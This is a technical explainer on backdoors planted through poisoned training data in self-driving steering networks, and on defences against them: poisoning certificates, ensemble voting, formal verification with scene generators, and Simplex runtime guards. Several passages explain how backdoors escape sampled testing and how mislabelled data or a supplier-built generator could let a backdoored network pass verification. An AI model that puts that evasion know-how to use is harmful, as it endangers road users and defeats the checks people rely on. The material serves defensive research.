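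The team reports that the backdoor succeeded about 99 percent of the time when that sub-network was running, with individual results ranging from 75.0 to 99.9 percent. Most of the other sub-networks the team checked were largely unaffected. The models were image classifiers trained on small photographs or German traffic signs. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, the attack gives criminals control of a vehicle, but the experiments did not include a steering network or a car.

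After ordinary poisoning, every sub-network the researchers sampled revealed the backdoor, so a tester needed to check only one. With VillainNet, they estimated that a tester would have to check an average of 66 to find one that revealed it, and between 15 and 250 depending on the version of the attack.

An average of 66 means that a tester who stops there could easily miss the backdoor. If one sub-network in 66 reveals it, the chance of missing it after $n$ random checks is

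$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{66}\right)^{n}.$$

That figure is 37 percent after 66 checks and falls below 5 percent after about 200. Georgia Tech reports that the researchers consider such checking infeasible. But if each check took 12 minutes, as SecureGaze's did, 200 would take 40 hours on one desktop computer. A carmaker could spare that time, though checks on a larger model would take longer.

A carmaker could also avoid random sampling by deciding in advance which sub-networks its cars may use. If it allowed only six, it could scan all six and block the rest.

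## The view that the effect of poisoned data can be bounded by proof

A scan of a finished network can miss a kind of backdoor that the scanner's designers did not expect. Some theorists therefore start with the training data and use a poisoning certificate to bound in advance the harm that a given amount of poisoning could do.

Let $D$ be the training data that a developer has, $\mathcal{T}(D)$ the set of all datasets that differ from it by at most the stated amount, and $M$ the training procedure, which turns data into weights. A certificate for an image $x$ is a number $\delta(x)$ such that

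$$\bigl|f_{M(D')}(x)-f_{M(D)}(x)\bigr|\le\delta(x)\quad\text{for every } D'\in\mathcal{T}(D).$$

This is a formal guarantee. It avoids one of the usual obstacles for steering networks, defining in pixels what counts as a clear road, because the specification only compares two networks on the same image. The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data either. If the data contains no more poison than the stated amount, the clean dataset is one of those in $\mathcal{T}(D)$, so the honest network's command is within $\delta(x)$ of the actual one. The certificate doesn't show that the honest network steers well.

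### Carrying an interval through training

A developer can't train a network on every dataset in $\mathcal{T}(D)$. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks the weights instead. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method.

The method gives every weight an interval with a lower limit $\theta_L$ and an upper limit $\theta_U$. At the start the two are equal, because the developer knows the starting weights. For each batch of training examples, the program first computes the range of outputs that the network could give for each example, and from that the range of each example's gradient. It then assumes that the attacker has poisoned the $n$ examples where this would do the most damage. This gives a lowest and a highest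 possible average gradient, $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, and the program updates the interval:

$$\theta_L\leftarrow\theta_L-\alpha\,\Delta_U,\qquad \theta_U\leftarrow\theta_U-\alpha\,\Delta_L.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. After the last batch, the intervals contain every set of weights that the permitted poisoning could have produced. The developer then runs an image through the network with intervals in place of weights to get the range of possible steering commands for that image.

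If an attacker can replace whole examples, a single absurd example could have an enormous gradient. The developer must therefore also train with clipping, which limits every gradient value to a fixed range.

The method assumes the worst case at every step, so it also covers an attacker who watches the training and adjusts the poison in response. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certificates specifically for this kind of attacker. They would matter to a carmaker that keeps retraining its network on new recordings.

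### A network with one weight

A network with a single weight $w$ and output $wx$ is enough to show how the method works and why its bounds become loose. Suppose $x=1$ in every example. The loss is $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, where $y$ is the label, so the gradient is $w-y$. Each batch has four examples, and the attacker can change one label per batch by up to 0.1. The learning rate is 0.4.

Suppose that $w$ starts at 0.5 and the labels in each batch average 1. Without an attacker, the gradient is −0.5 and the weight moves to 0.7. An attacker who moves one label in four by 0.1 changes the average label by 0.025, and the learning rate reduces the effect on the weight to 0.01. After one step the weight is therefore between 0.69 and 0.71, and this range is exact.

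In the second step, interval arithmetic looks for the lowest gradient and finds 0.69 − 1.025 = −0.335. It then applies this gradient to the highest weight:

$$0.71-0.4\times(-0.335)=0.844.$$

But that gradient was computed at a weight of 0.69, and the weight can't be both 0.69 and 0.71. If an attacker had pushed the weight to 0.71, the gradient would be −0.315 and the next step would raise the weight to only 0.836. The clean value after two steps is 0.82, so the method gives an uncertainty of ±0.024 when the true worst case is ±0.016.

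The gap grows quickly. The true uncertainty shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each step before the attacker adds another 0.01, because training pulls the weight back towards the labels. Interval arithmetic loses this connection and multiplies the uncertainty by 1.4 instead. After $t$ steps, the two are

$$0.025\,(1-0.6^{t})\quad\text{and}\quad 0.025\,(1.4^{t}-1).$$

| Training steps | True worst case | Interval arithmetic |
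|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.010 | ±0.010 |
| 2 | ±0.016 | ±0.024 |
| 5 | ±0.023 | ±0.109 |
| 10 | ±0.025 | ±0.698 |
| 20 | ±0.025 | ±20.9 |

After 20 steps the bound is still valid, but it is useless.

The bounds are even looser for a real network, for two reasons. The program picks the $n$ most damaging examples separately for each weight, but a real attacker has to choose one set for all the weights. The ranges also tend to widen exponentially with the number of layers. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than developers normally use. A larger batch helps because a fixed number of poisoned examples then has less effect on the average.

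### False labels in PilotNet's training

The 2024 paper computes a certificate for PilotNet, one of the few computed for any steering network. The team first trained the network on videos 2 to 6 of Udacity's driving dataset. It then fine-tuned only the fully connected layers on video 1, which has difficult lighting, and allowed for false steering labels during this stage.

Each batch had 10,000 images. About 7,000 came from the earlier videos, which the team treated as clean, and 3,000 were new and possibly poisoned. Training made two passes through the dataset of 31,573 images, so there were probably only six to eight steps, few enough to keep the intervals from exploding. Computing the bounds added little time, with each step taking 53 seconds compared with 42 for ordinary training.

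Sosnin and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the error on video 1. The certified error, a proved upper limit on the mean squared error, rose as they allowed more false labels, and how fast it rose depended strongly on how much each label could change. They show these results as curves and don't give the numbers in the text.

The one-weight example suggests why both the number of altered labels and the size of each change matter. If $n$ labels in a batch of $b$ can each move by $\nu$, the average label moves by at most $n\nu/b$, so doubling either the number or the size doubles the first step's uncertainty. In the case the team illustrated with steering angles, 300 labels per batch, a tenth of the new images, could each move by 0.01, which would shift the average label by at most 0.0003.

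A change of 0.01 is also small for an attacker. If the labels are in radians, as they were when Costales and colleagues used Udacity's data, a change of 0.01 is about 0.6 degrees. Their backdoor was meant to turn the car by 0.8 radians, 80 times as much. This certificate would not cover a labeler who changed labels by that amount. It also would not cover anyone who added a sticker to the images, since the test allowed only the labels to change.

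The same paper gives clearer figures for a network that sorts eye scans into normal and abnormal. The team fine-tuned it on a type of scan it had not seen before, with 3,000 of the new scans in each batch. About 600 of these had to be mislabelled before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network. Any change in the weights can shift a steering command slightly, but a yes-or-no classifier's answer changes only if the error is large enough.

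A developer also has to decide how many poisoned examples to allow for, because the guarantee holds for $n$ poisoned examples per batch. If the poison is scattered at random, the developer can calculate a suitable $n$ from the fraction of new images that are poisoned. When that fraction is 1 percent, for example, a batch with 3,000 new images contains 30 poisoned ones on average and very rarely more than 50. But the proof can't establish the fraction, so the developer needs some other basis for it. A supplier that provided all the driving data could have changed all of it.

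### A backdoor in the starting weights

For a buyer of pretrained weights, the main limitation is that the intervals begin with zero width. The calculation compares fine-tuning on clean data with fine-tuning on poisoned data, and both start from the same downloaded network. Any backdoor already in that network is present in both cases, so even a perfect certificate with $\delta(x)=0$ would not rule it out. In the PilotNet test, fine-tuning did not change the convolutional layers, so a malicious supplier's backdoor in those layers would have remained intact.

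Sosnin and colleagues note that a developer could relax the assumption of fixed starting weights, but this would require more computation and loosen the bounds. The buyer would have to start from intervals wide enough to include the weights an honest supplier would have delivered, which nobody knows. Wide intervals would also grow quickly. In the one-weight example, a starting uncertainty of ±0.1 would become ±3.6 after ten steps, even though the starting weight would actually have almost no effect by then.

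The guarantee also depends on a fixed order of the training examples and fixed settings such as the learning rate. A developer who shuffles the data and trains again needs a new certificate.

### From steering error to crashes

The certified error for PilotNet is an average over recorded images, so, like an average test score, it can be low even if the network makes a rare, disastrous error. For example, a mean squared error of 0.0001 over 10,000 images could come from an error of 1 radian on one image and no error on the others.

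A separate range for each image is more useful. The car could compute it for every camera image as it arrives, including an image with the attacker's sticker in it, and treat a wide range as a warning. But the car can still crash when the range is narrow, since a lasting error of 0.005 in PilotNet's curvature is enough to move it out of its lane. A bound computed on recorded images is also an open-loop result, so it doesn't cover the images the car would see after its first wrong command.

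Ruling out triggers before the car goes on the road is harder. The developer has to bound the outputs over every combination of weights in the intervals and images that the attacker could make by adding a trigger. With the eye scans, allowing each pixel value to change by just 0.009 pushed the guaranteed accuracy below 50 percent, even without any poisoned training data. This difficulty comes from verifying a finished network, whoever trained it.

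### Exact answers for very small models

The bound in the one-weight example was loose because the calculation treated one weight as if it could have two values at once. Mixed-integer programming, which solves optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, can avoid this. Each training example gets a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise. The training steps become equations that link the variables, and a solver searches for the attack that does the most damage. In the one-weight example, it would return the correct ±0.016.

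Sosnin and colleagues compared the two approaches on a ten-weight classifier trained on 128 points arranged in two crescents. The attacker could flip one label. Interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds, and its intervals for the weights had a total width of 340. The exact method took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3. The team also tried every possible flip and confirmed that each limit of the exact intervals was reached by at least one of them.

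*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) combines the training, the attack and the final test in a single optimization problem. As the solver runs, it finds stronger attacks and proves tighter limits on the damage any attack could do. The answer is exact when the damage from the strongest attack found equals the limit. If time runs out first, the limit is still valid.

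The largest of the three datasets had 320 training examples, and every model was a single linear layer with at most about a dozen weights. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. In all these tests, the older interval methods guaranteed only that accuracy would be at least 0 percent, because they need much more data to give a useful bound.

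PilotNet is far too large for the exact method, which needs a separate whole-number variable for each neuron, image and training step to record whether the neuron is active. The fully connected layers that the 2024 experiment fine-tuned have 160 such neurons, so one batch of 10,000 images would need 1.6 million variables.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a shortcut for a special kind of network. When a network's layers are infinitely wide, its training has a much simpler mathematical equivalent. With strong enough regularisation (a penalty that limits how closely the network fits its data), the output becomes a weighted sum of the training labels:

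$$\text{output for image } t=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i y_i\,Q_{t,i}\Bigr).$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and $Q_{t,i}$ is the similarity between image $t$ and training image $i$, as computed by the network. The attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most to the current answer, one after another, until the sign changes, and the number of flips this takes is the exact limit.

On CIFAR-10, the team could still guarantee some correct answers even if an attacker flipped 1,000 labels, 2 percent of the training data. But real networks have finite width, so they match the formula only approximately. The team also took its image features from a pretrained network and assumed that the attacker changed only the labels, so the guarantee again does not cover a malicious supplier of the features.

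### Voting among separately trained models

Another kind of certificate relies on voting and doesn't require any analysis of the training steps. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, trained one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. A poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers choose "stop" and 200 choose "yield", each vote switched from "stop" to "yield" narrows the gap of 500 by two, so an attacker who has poisoned fewer than 250 parts can't change the result.

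On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at least half of the test images kept their label even if an attacker had inserted 500 images into the training data. On CIFAR-10, which is harder to learn, the same guarantee held for nine inserted images. When Sosnin and colleagues compared their intervals with voting on flipped MNIST labels, voting gave the stronger guarantee every time, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the intervals took seconds.

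Steering commands can't be counted as votes, because two models rarely output exactly the same number. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, solved this by taking the median. An average would not work, since a single poisoned model with an extreme output could move it as far as the attacker liked. If $T$ models give outputs, $T$ is odd, and $k$ of the outputs are no higher than some limit, the median stays below that limit as long as the attacker controls at most

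$$R=k-\frac{T+1}{2}$$

of the models. Suppose a developer trains 101 PilotNets on separate data, and for some image 96 of them output a curvature of at most 0.007. The attacker would need to control more than 96 − 51 = 45 models to push the median above 0.007. The same calculation gives a lower limit.

Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee up to half of their predictions when an attacker had corrupted 1 percent of the training data, and up to 30 percent when the attacker had corrupted 4 percent. Their proof works for any type of model, so it applies to steering without change. It seems the most practical of these certificates for a small steering network. A set of 101 PilotNets has about 25 million weights, fewer than KE:SAI's single network, while 101 copies of Alpamayo 1 would have more than a trillion.

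The need for more data is harder to avoid. Udacity's 31,573 images would leave each of the 101 models with about 313, far too few to learn to steer. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this is a limit on every defence. If a task needs at least $m$ clean examples to learn and the developer has $N$, then under the conjecture no method can withstand much more than $N/m$ poisoned examples, and voting comes within a constant factor of that. PilotNet had 2.6 million images, so if 26,000 are enough to learn to steer, which is a guess, $N/m$ is about 100. An attacker who put a sticker on a few thousand images would probably exceed the limit.

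A developer who knows where the data came from could strengthen the certificate by keeping each supplier's data, or each recording, in a single part. The certificate depends on the number of poisoned parts, so a labeler who corrupts thousands of images in one part still controls only one model. Splitting the data this way requires good provenance records and many independent suppliers.

Researchers disagree about whether voting protects against triggers. Sosnin and colleagues write that voting methods can't be used to reason about backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists backdoors among the attacks that voting stops, assuming the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. Both positions are reasonable, because the vote on an image with a sticker is as secure as the vote on any other image, but the proof doesn't show that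 models trained on clean data would steer correctly when the sticker is present. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) extend the certificate to cover changes to the test image by adding random noise to the training and test data, but their method works only for classifiers.

Later work has reduced the number of models that voting needs. The original proof assumes that an attacker can take over a model with one false label, which is usually too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how many flipped labels each of their very wide networks could withstand. With ten networks on CIFAR-10, half of the correct answers were safe against 219 flipped labels, compared with 173 when they used 1,000 networks. Using fewer networks gives each one more of the data, which would also help with steering, but nobody has made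 an equally precise calculation for a network like PilotNet.

Voting offers no more protection than the interval method if the developer starts from downloaded weights. A developer short of data would be tempted to use the same pretrained image encoder in all 101 models. If that encoder has a backdoor, the trigger can shift every model's output in the same direction, which also shifts the median.

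## Why a finished steering network has no formal safety guarantee

A formal safety guarantee would require a proof about the finished network and the car it drives. A poisoning certificate only compares the network with the one that clean data would have produced, so it can't show that either steers safely. A safety proof covering every image the camera could deliver would include images with an attacker's trigger, so a buyer could accept the network no matter who had trained it. Nobody has produced such a proof for a car on open roads.

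### What a proof would need

Let $s_t$ be the situation at time step $t$, meaning the car's position, heading and speed and everything around it. The camera turns the situation into an image $h(s_t,\omega_t)$, where $\omega_t$ stands for whatever else affects the picture, such as the light, rain on the lens or a sticker on a sign. The network $f_w$ turns the image into a command, and a function $G$ describes how the car and the road respond:

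$$s_{t+1}=G\bigl(s_t,\;f_w(h(s_t,\omega_t))\bigr).$$

The proof must show that the situation $s_t$ stays within a safe set at every step, from every permitted start and for every possible $\omega_t$. This requires a specification (the safe set), a description of every possible image, a model of the car and road, and a method that can handle a network as large as $f_w$.

Engineers can easily write a specification for keeping to an empty lane, for example that the car never moves more than 80 centimetres from the middle. A full specification for open roads is harder to write because it would have to settle every exception in advance. For example, a car should leave its lane to avoid a fallen branch, unless another car is coming. The model of the road is also incomplete, because textbook equations describe how a car turns at moderate speed but no equation predicts what a pedestrian will do next.

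The worst problem is probably specifying which images a guarantee should cover. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that even for an aircraft that follows a runway by camera, someone would have to define in pixels every image that looks like a runway. Requiring correct steering on every possible image doesn't work either, because nearly all of them are noise for which no command is right. PilotNet's input has 39,600 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 95,000 digits.

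Verification tools calculate with whole sets of images rather than testing them one by one, much as Abstract Gradient Training calculates with intervals of weights. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verification is still NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as networks grow. The tools that work on large networks are therefore usually incomplete. Whatever they prove is true, but they often fail to prove other true statements.

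### Small changes to one image

Most existing proofs start from one recorded image and allow every pixel value to change a little. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, define this property, local robustness, for a network with a single output:

$$\|\tilde x\|_\infty<\delta\;\Rightarrow\;|f_w(x+\tilde x)-f_w(x)|<\epsilon.$$

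Here $\tilde x$ is the change to the image $x$, and $\|\tilde x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. One such proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the original. Suppose $\delta$ is two brightness steps out of 255. A yellow sticker on a grey sign changes some values by 100 steps or more, so the proof doesn't apply to an image with the sticker. It usually doesn't apply to the next video frame either, because the edges of the lane markings have moved.

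MetaRoom is a set of test problems for checking whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the contest proved 93 of MetaRoom's 100 properties. But the camera movements are on the scale of ten micrometres, a distance that a car at 20 metres per second covers in half a millionth of a second.

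Robustness on single images also doesn't show that a vehicle stays on course, because small errors can add up. Julian and colleagues trained a small network to steer a simulated aircraft along a runway from camera images. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds. The team then used a verification tool to find the change to each image that would push the steering furthest, with each pixel changed by at most 2.8 percent of the brightness range. Over 26 steps, these changes took the aircraft more than ten metres off the centre line. At 2.7 percent the search found no failure, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

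### Replacing the camera with a generator

People who think a proof is within reach argue that an engineer can define safety in terms of the vehicle's position, without having to define a road in pixels. A second neural network can learn what the camera shows from each position. Katz and colleagues applied this idea to the network that Julian and colleagues trained.

That network receives a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, $p$, and the error in its heading in degrees, $\theta$. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

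$$\phi=-0.74\,p-0.44\,\theta.$$

An aircraft that is 5 metres to one side and points straight ahead would thus steer 3.7 degrees back towards the centre.

The team recorded 10,000 images along 200 metres of runway in a flight simulator, with the position and heading for each. It used them to train a generator, a network that produces an image to match a given position and heading. The generator also takes two other numbers, which account for differences that position and heading don't determine, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. During training, a second network classified images as real or generated, and the generator's weights were adjusted to make it misclassify them. The team then trained a simpler generator to imitate the first, because most verification tools could handle only simple types of network.

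The steering network takes the generator's output as its input, so the team joined the two into one network that turns four numbers into a steering angle. The team then divided all positions and headings into a 128 by 128 grid of 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the joined network could give anywhere in the cell, whatever the two extra numbers were.

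The aircraft's motion follows two equations,

$$p\leftarrow p+v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi,$$

where $v$ is its speed of 5 metres per second, $L$ the 5 metres between its front and back wheels, and $\Delta t$ the time step. Putting the extreme angles into these equations gives every cell that the aircraft might reach next. Cells beyond the edge of the runway count as failures, and so does any cell from which the aircraft might reach a failure. Once the program has applied this rule to the whole grid, the aircraft cannot leave the runway from any cell that remains.

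The proof succeeded for starting positions anywhere across the 20-metre width of the runway if the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead. It failed for cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn. In a second calculation, the aircraft started anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the set of possible positions shrank to a small region near the centre line and stayed there.

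This is a closed-loop guarantee for a network that steers from images, and probably the best evidence that such proofs are possible, but it covers only images that the generator can make. The same network, with a similar steering formula, had steered off the runway when Julian and colleagues altered its images. The results are compatible, because the altered images were most likely ones the generator cannot make.

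Katz and colleagues measured that range by finding, for every recorded image, the closest image the generator could make. For the generator they used, the worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. A version they rejected left out large parts of the centre-line dashes. A proof with that version would have been just as valid mathematically, but would have covered little more than the stretches of runway between the dashes.

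The grid also grows quickly. A road would require at least four more numbers, for the car's speed, the curvature of the lane and the two coordinates of one other vehicle. With 128 steps for each of the six numbers, there would be 4.4 trillion cells. A computer that checked a thousand cells per second would need about 140 years.

### SEVIN and the steering of cars

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) used a method called SEVIN to verify networks that steer a car. An autopilot first drives a simulated car around a track while the program records camera images and steering commands. One network then learns to compress each image to eight numbers, and a second, the generator, learns to rebuild the image from them. Joining the generator to the steering network reduces the number of inputs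 from 5,120 grey pixels to eight.

SEVIN groups the images by their steering commands, without using the car's position. It encloses each group's compressed images in a flat-sided region, leaving out extreme ones and adding a small margin. A verification tool then checks the steering command for every point in the region. The team wrote two safety specifications about the direction of the turn and three performance specifications about its size.

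They tested NvidiaNet, which is apparently a version of PilotNet, and ResNet18, a widely used image network. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but the standard ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, more than 40 times as many as PilotNet. On clean images, both networks met all five specifications, and each proof took less than a second. The team then repeated the checks on sets of images that included brighter and darker copies.

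| Command recorded with the images | Required output | NvidiaNet, brightness ±20% or ±40% | ResNet18, ±20% or ±40% | ResNet18, ±50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0 or less | proved | proved | proved |
| Positive | 0 or more | proved | proved | not proved |
| −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.4 to −0.1 | proved | proved | proved |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | proved | proved | proved |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | not proved | proved | not proved |

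Motion blur caused less trouble. The only failure was NvidiaNet's, on the last specification, with a blur of three or four pixels.

The two safety specifications are very weak. A network that always outputs zero would satisfy both, even though it would drive off the road at a bend. The performance specifications rule out such a network, but they accept a command of 0.1 where the bend requires 0.4. The checks are also open-loop, though Parameshwaran and Wang plan to add a vehicle model in later work.

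### A guarantee with a probability attached

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, returned to closed-loop proofs but gave up checking every starting position. They draw starting positions at random. For each one, a verification tool tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for a set number of steps in every scene the generator can make. If $V$ of $N$ proofs succeed, then with confidence $1-\delta$

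$$\Pr(\text{safe})\;\ge\;\frac{V}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The team used 2,000 starts. At 95 percent confidence, this makes the formula's last term 0.030, so even if every proof succeeded, the formula would guarantee safety from only 97 percent of starts. The $3/n$ rule for tests without a failure would raise this to 99.85 percent. A carmaker would want a far smaller risk, and the guarantee also covers only a limited number of steps.

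Ma and colleagues also trained their networks to be easier to verify. They added a term to the training error that is larger when the range of possible positions widens faster, and they trained more often on the starts that were hardest to prove safe. In simulated aircraft taxiing, simulated lane following and tests with a one-tenth-scale car, this gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three competing methods. This supports the hopeful view, because it shows that developers can train a network to make its safety easier to prove.

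The guarantee rests on an assumption about the generator $g$:

$$\sup_{s,\omega}\;\inf_{z}\;\|h(s,\omega)-g(s,z)\|\le\epsilon.$$

In words, for every situation $s$ and set of conditions $\omega$, some choice of the generator's extra numbers $z$ gives an image within $\epsilon$ of the real one. Ma and colleagues don't prove this, but they say it requires enough training data and a sufficiently expressive generator. Their generator produces grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, and they adapted it for the scale car with only 400 hand-labelled images.

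### When the network is untrusted

Suppose a carmaker buys a network that steers right when a certain sticker is in view, and tries to verify it with a scene generator trained on the carmaker's own clean recordings. None of the recordings contains the sticker, so the generator is unlikely ever to produce it. The carmaker may well correctly prove that the car stays in its lane in every scene the generator can make. But the proof doesn't cover other scenes, so an attacker could still use the sticker to steer the car out of its lane.

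Shrinking the images doesn't necessarily remove the sticker's effect on the network. To prepare an image for the aircraft network, Julian and colleagues split it into 128 boxes of 256 pixels and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each. A bright sticker covering 16 of the 32,768 pixels could therefore set the value of a whole box.

If the carmaker instead trains the generator on the supplier's poisoned recordings, the outcome depends on the position labels, because Katz and colleagues' method uses the vehicle's true position. If the labels are correct and the generator learns to draw the sticker, the tool will detect that the network turns right in the middle of a straight lane. The proof will then fail, which may expose the backdoor. But the generator may not learn to draw the sticker, because the poisoned images may be only a few thousand among millions, and the generator that Katz and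 colleagues rejected failed to reproduce even the dashes on the centre line.

With SEVIN, poisoned labels could help a backdoored network pass verification. For example, an image of a straight road with a sticker might be falsely labelled with a steering command of 0.3. SEVIN puts this image in the group for which the network must output between 0.1 and 0.4. The backdoored network outputs a value in that range, so the proof would treat the planted turn as correct driving. A supplier who also provided the generator could leave out any scene that would expose the backdoor.

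The carmaker could try to cover unknown stickers by requiring that the steering not change, whatever a small patch of the image contains. The carmaker can state this requirement precisely without knowing the trigger. But a patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 free colour values and fits into PilotNet's input in 10,887 places, and the tool would have to repeat the check for every scene. The requirement would also be wrong for some patches, such as one showing a barrier across the lane, which should change the steering. None of the three generator studies attempted such a proof.

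### How large a network the tools can handle

The 2026 competition tested 13 tools on 3,618 problems. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties that the organisers had set for VGG-16. These properties concerned pixel changes to individual photographs.

| Network | Weights | Size relative to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
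| PilotNet | 250,000 | 1/550 |
| KE:SAI's driving network | 68 million | 1/2 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 2 billion | 14 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 10.5 billion | 76 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 246 |

PilotNet is well within this range, so the specification and the images are bigger obstacles than its size. The joined network from the aircraft study is about as large, with 203,000 weights, and nine tools solved all 60 problems about it.

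A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition also included three classifiers of German traffic signs with fewer than two million weights each. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, which allowed pixel values to change by 1 to 15 steps. For 36 of them, α,β-CROWN found an altered image that the network misclassified. Another set of 21 problems used networks with up to 68 million weights that generate a picture of a car ahead and then estimate its distance. The best tools proved 8 of these properties and found counterexamples to 12.

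Transformers, the type of network behind Alpamayo's vision-language part, are even harder to verify. The competition's main transformer test used two small image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 weights, and allowed pixel values to change by one step. The test's organisers had removed the easiest problems. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the judges penalised ten of its answers on other problems. The vision-language part of Alpamayo 1 is more than 100,000 times as large as either classifier.

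Outside the competition, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights. The proofs cover only attention in early layers, the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. In the second layer, the method certified 48 percent of cases for input changes of 0.001, while an established method certified 0.2 percent. A proof about a driving path would have to continue through every layer to the output.

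The tools are improving fast, which is the best reason to expect larger proofs. One set of 186 problems concerns small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first attempted them, some took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem. One of these, Vibecheck, came second overall in the competition, and its developers built it in two months by having an AI model write the code. The competition's new specification format can also describe several networks at once. A buyer could use it to check whether an untrusted network ever differs from a trusted one by more than a set amount, but would still have to specify which images the check covers.

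A successful proof also has to hold on the car's computer. Many tools produce proofs that assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round their results, and Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the verdict in borderline cases. A developer can allow for this with a small safety margin. Errors in the tools are harder to allow for, and even the competition's winning tool gave one answer that the judges counted as wrong. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output a proof that other software can check.

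Formally verifying Alpamayo will probably remain infeasible for some time, so engineers who want a guarantee for a car that uses it may do better to prove something about a much simpler runtime guard.

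## The view that the car should be safe even if the network is not

Many safety engineers would let an untrusted steering network drive but have a simple runtime guard that can overrule it. A safety proof would then only need to cover the guard and its backup controller, so the size of the network would no longer matter. The guard also doesn't need to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary mistake, because it only checks where a command would take the car.

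### An unverified driver and a verified backup

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. A complex controller, here the steering network, normally drives, and a switch determines when to transfer control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

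Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, explain when the switch should act. Engineers first define a safe region, which contains no collisions or other unacceptable outcomes. Within it they find a smaller recovery region $R$, made up of the situations from which the backup can always keep the car in the safe region. Let $s$ be the current situation, $u$ the network's command, $G(s,u)$ the situation it would lead to and $b(s)$ the backup's command. The car then carries out

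$$\begin{cases}u & \text{if } G(s,u)\in R,\\ b(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the car starts in $R$, every command from the network either keeps it there or triggers a switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the car safe. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights or on who trained them.

Suppose that a backdoored network outputs a curvature of 0.005 on a straight road at 20 metres per second. The car accelerates sideways at $20^2\times 0.005=2$ metres per second squared, so after $t$ seconds it has drifted $t^2$ metres and is moving sideways at $2t$ metres per second. Suppose also that it must stay within 80 centimetres of the middle of the lane, and that the backup can steer back with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. Stopping the drift takes another $(2t)^2/(2\times 4)=0.5\,t^2$ metres, so the car is in the recovery region as long as

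$$t^2+0.5\,t^2\le 0.8.$$

The guard must therefore take over within 0.73 seconds, when the car is 53 centimetres from the middle. The backup stops the drift at 80 centimetres and steers back. (A real guard would have to act a little earlier, because the wheels take time to turn.)

Aircraft already use similar designs. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, according to Chow and colleagues. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground and whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. A car has no single manoeuvre that is safe everywhere, since even stopping in the lane can cause a crash on a fast road.

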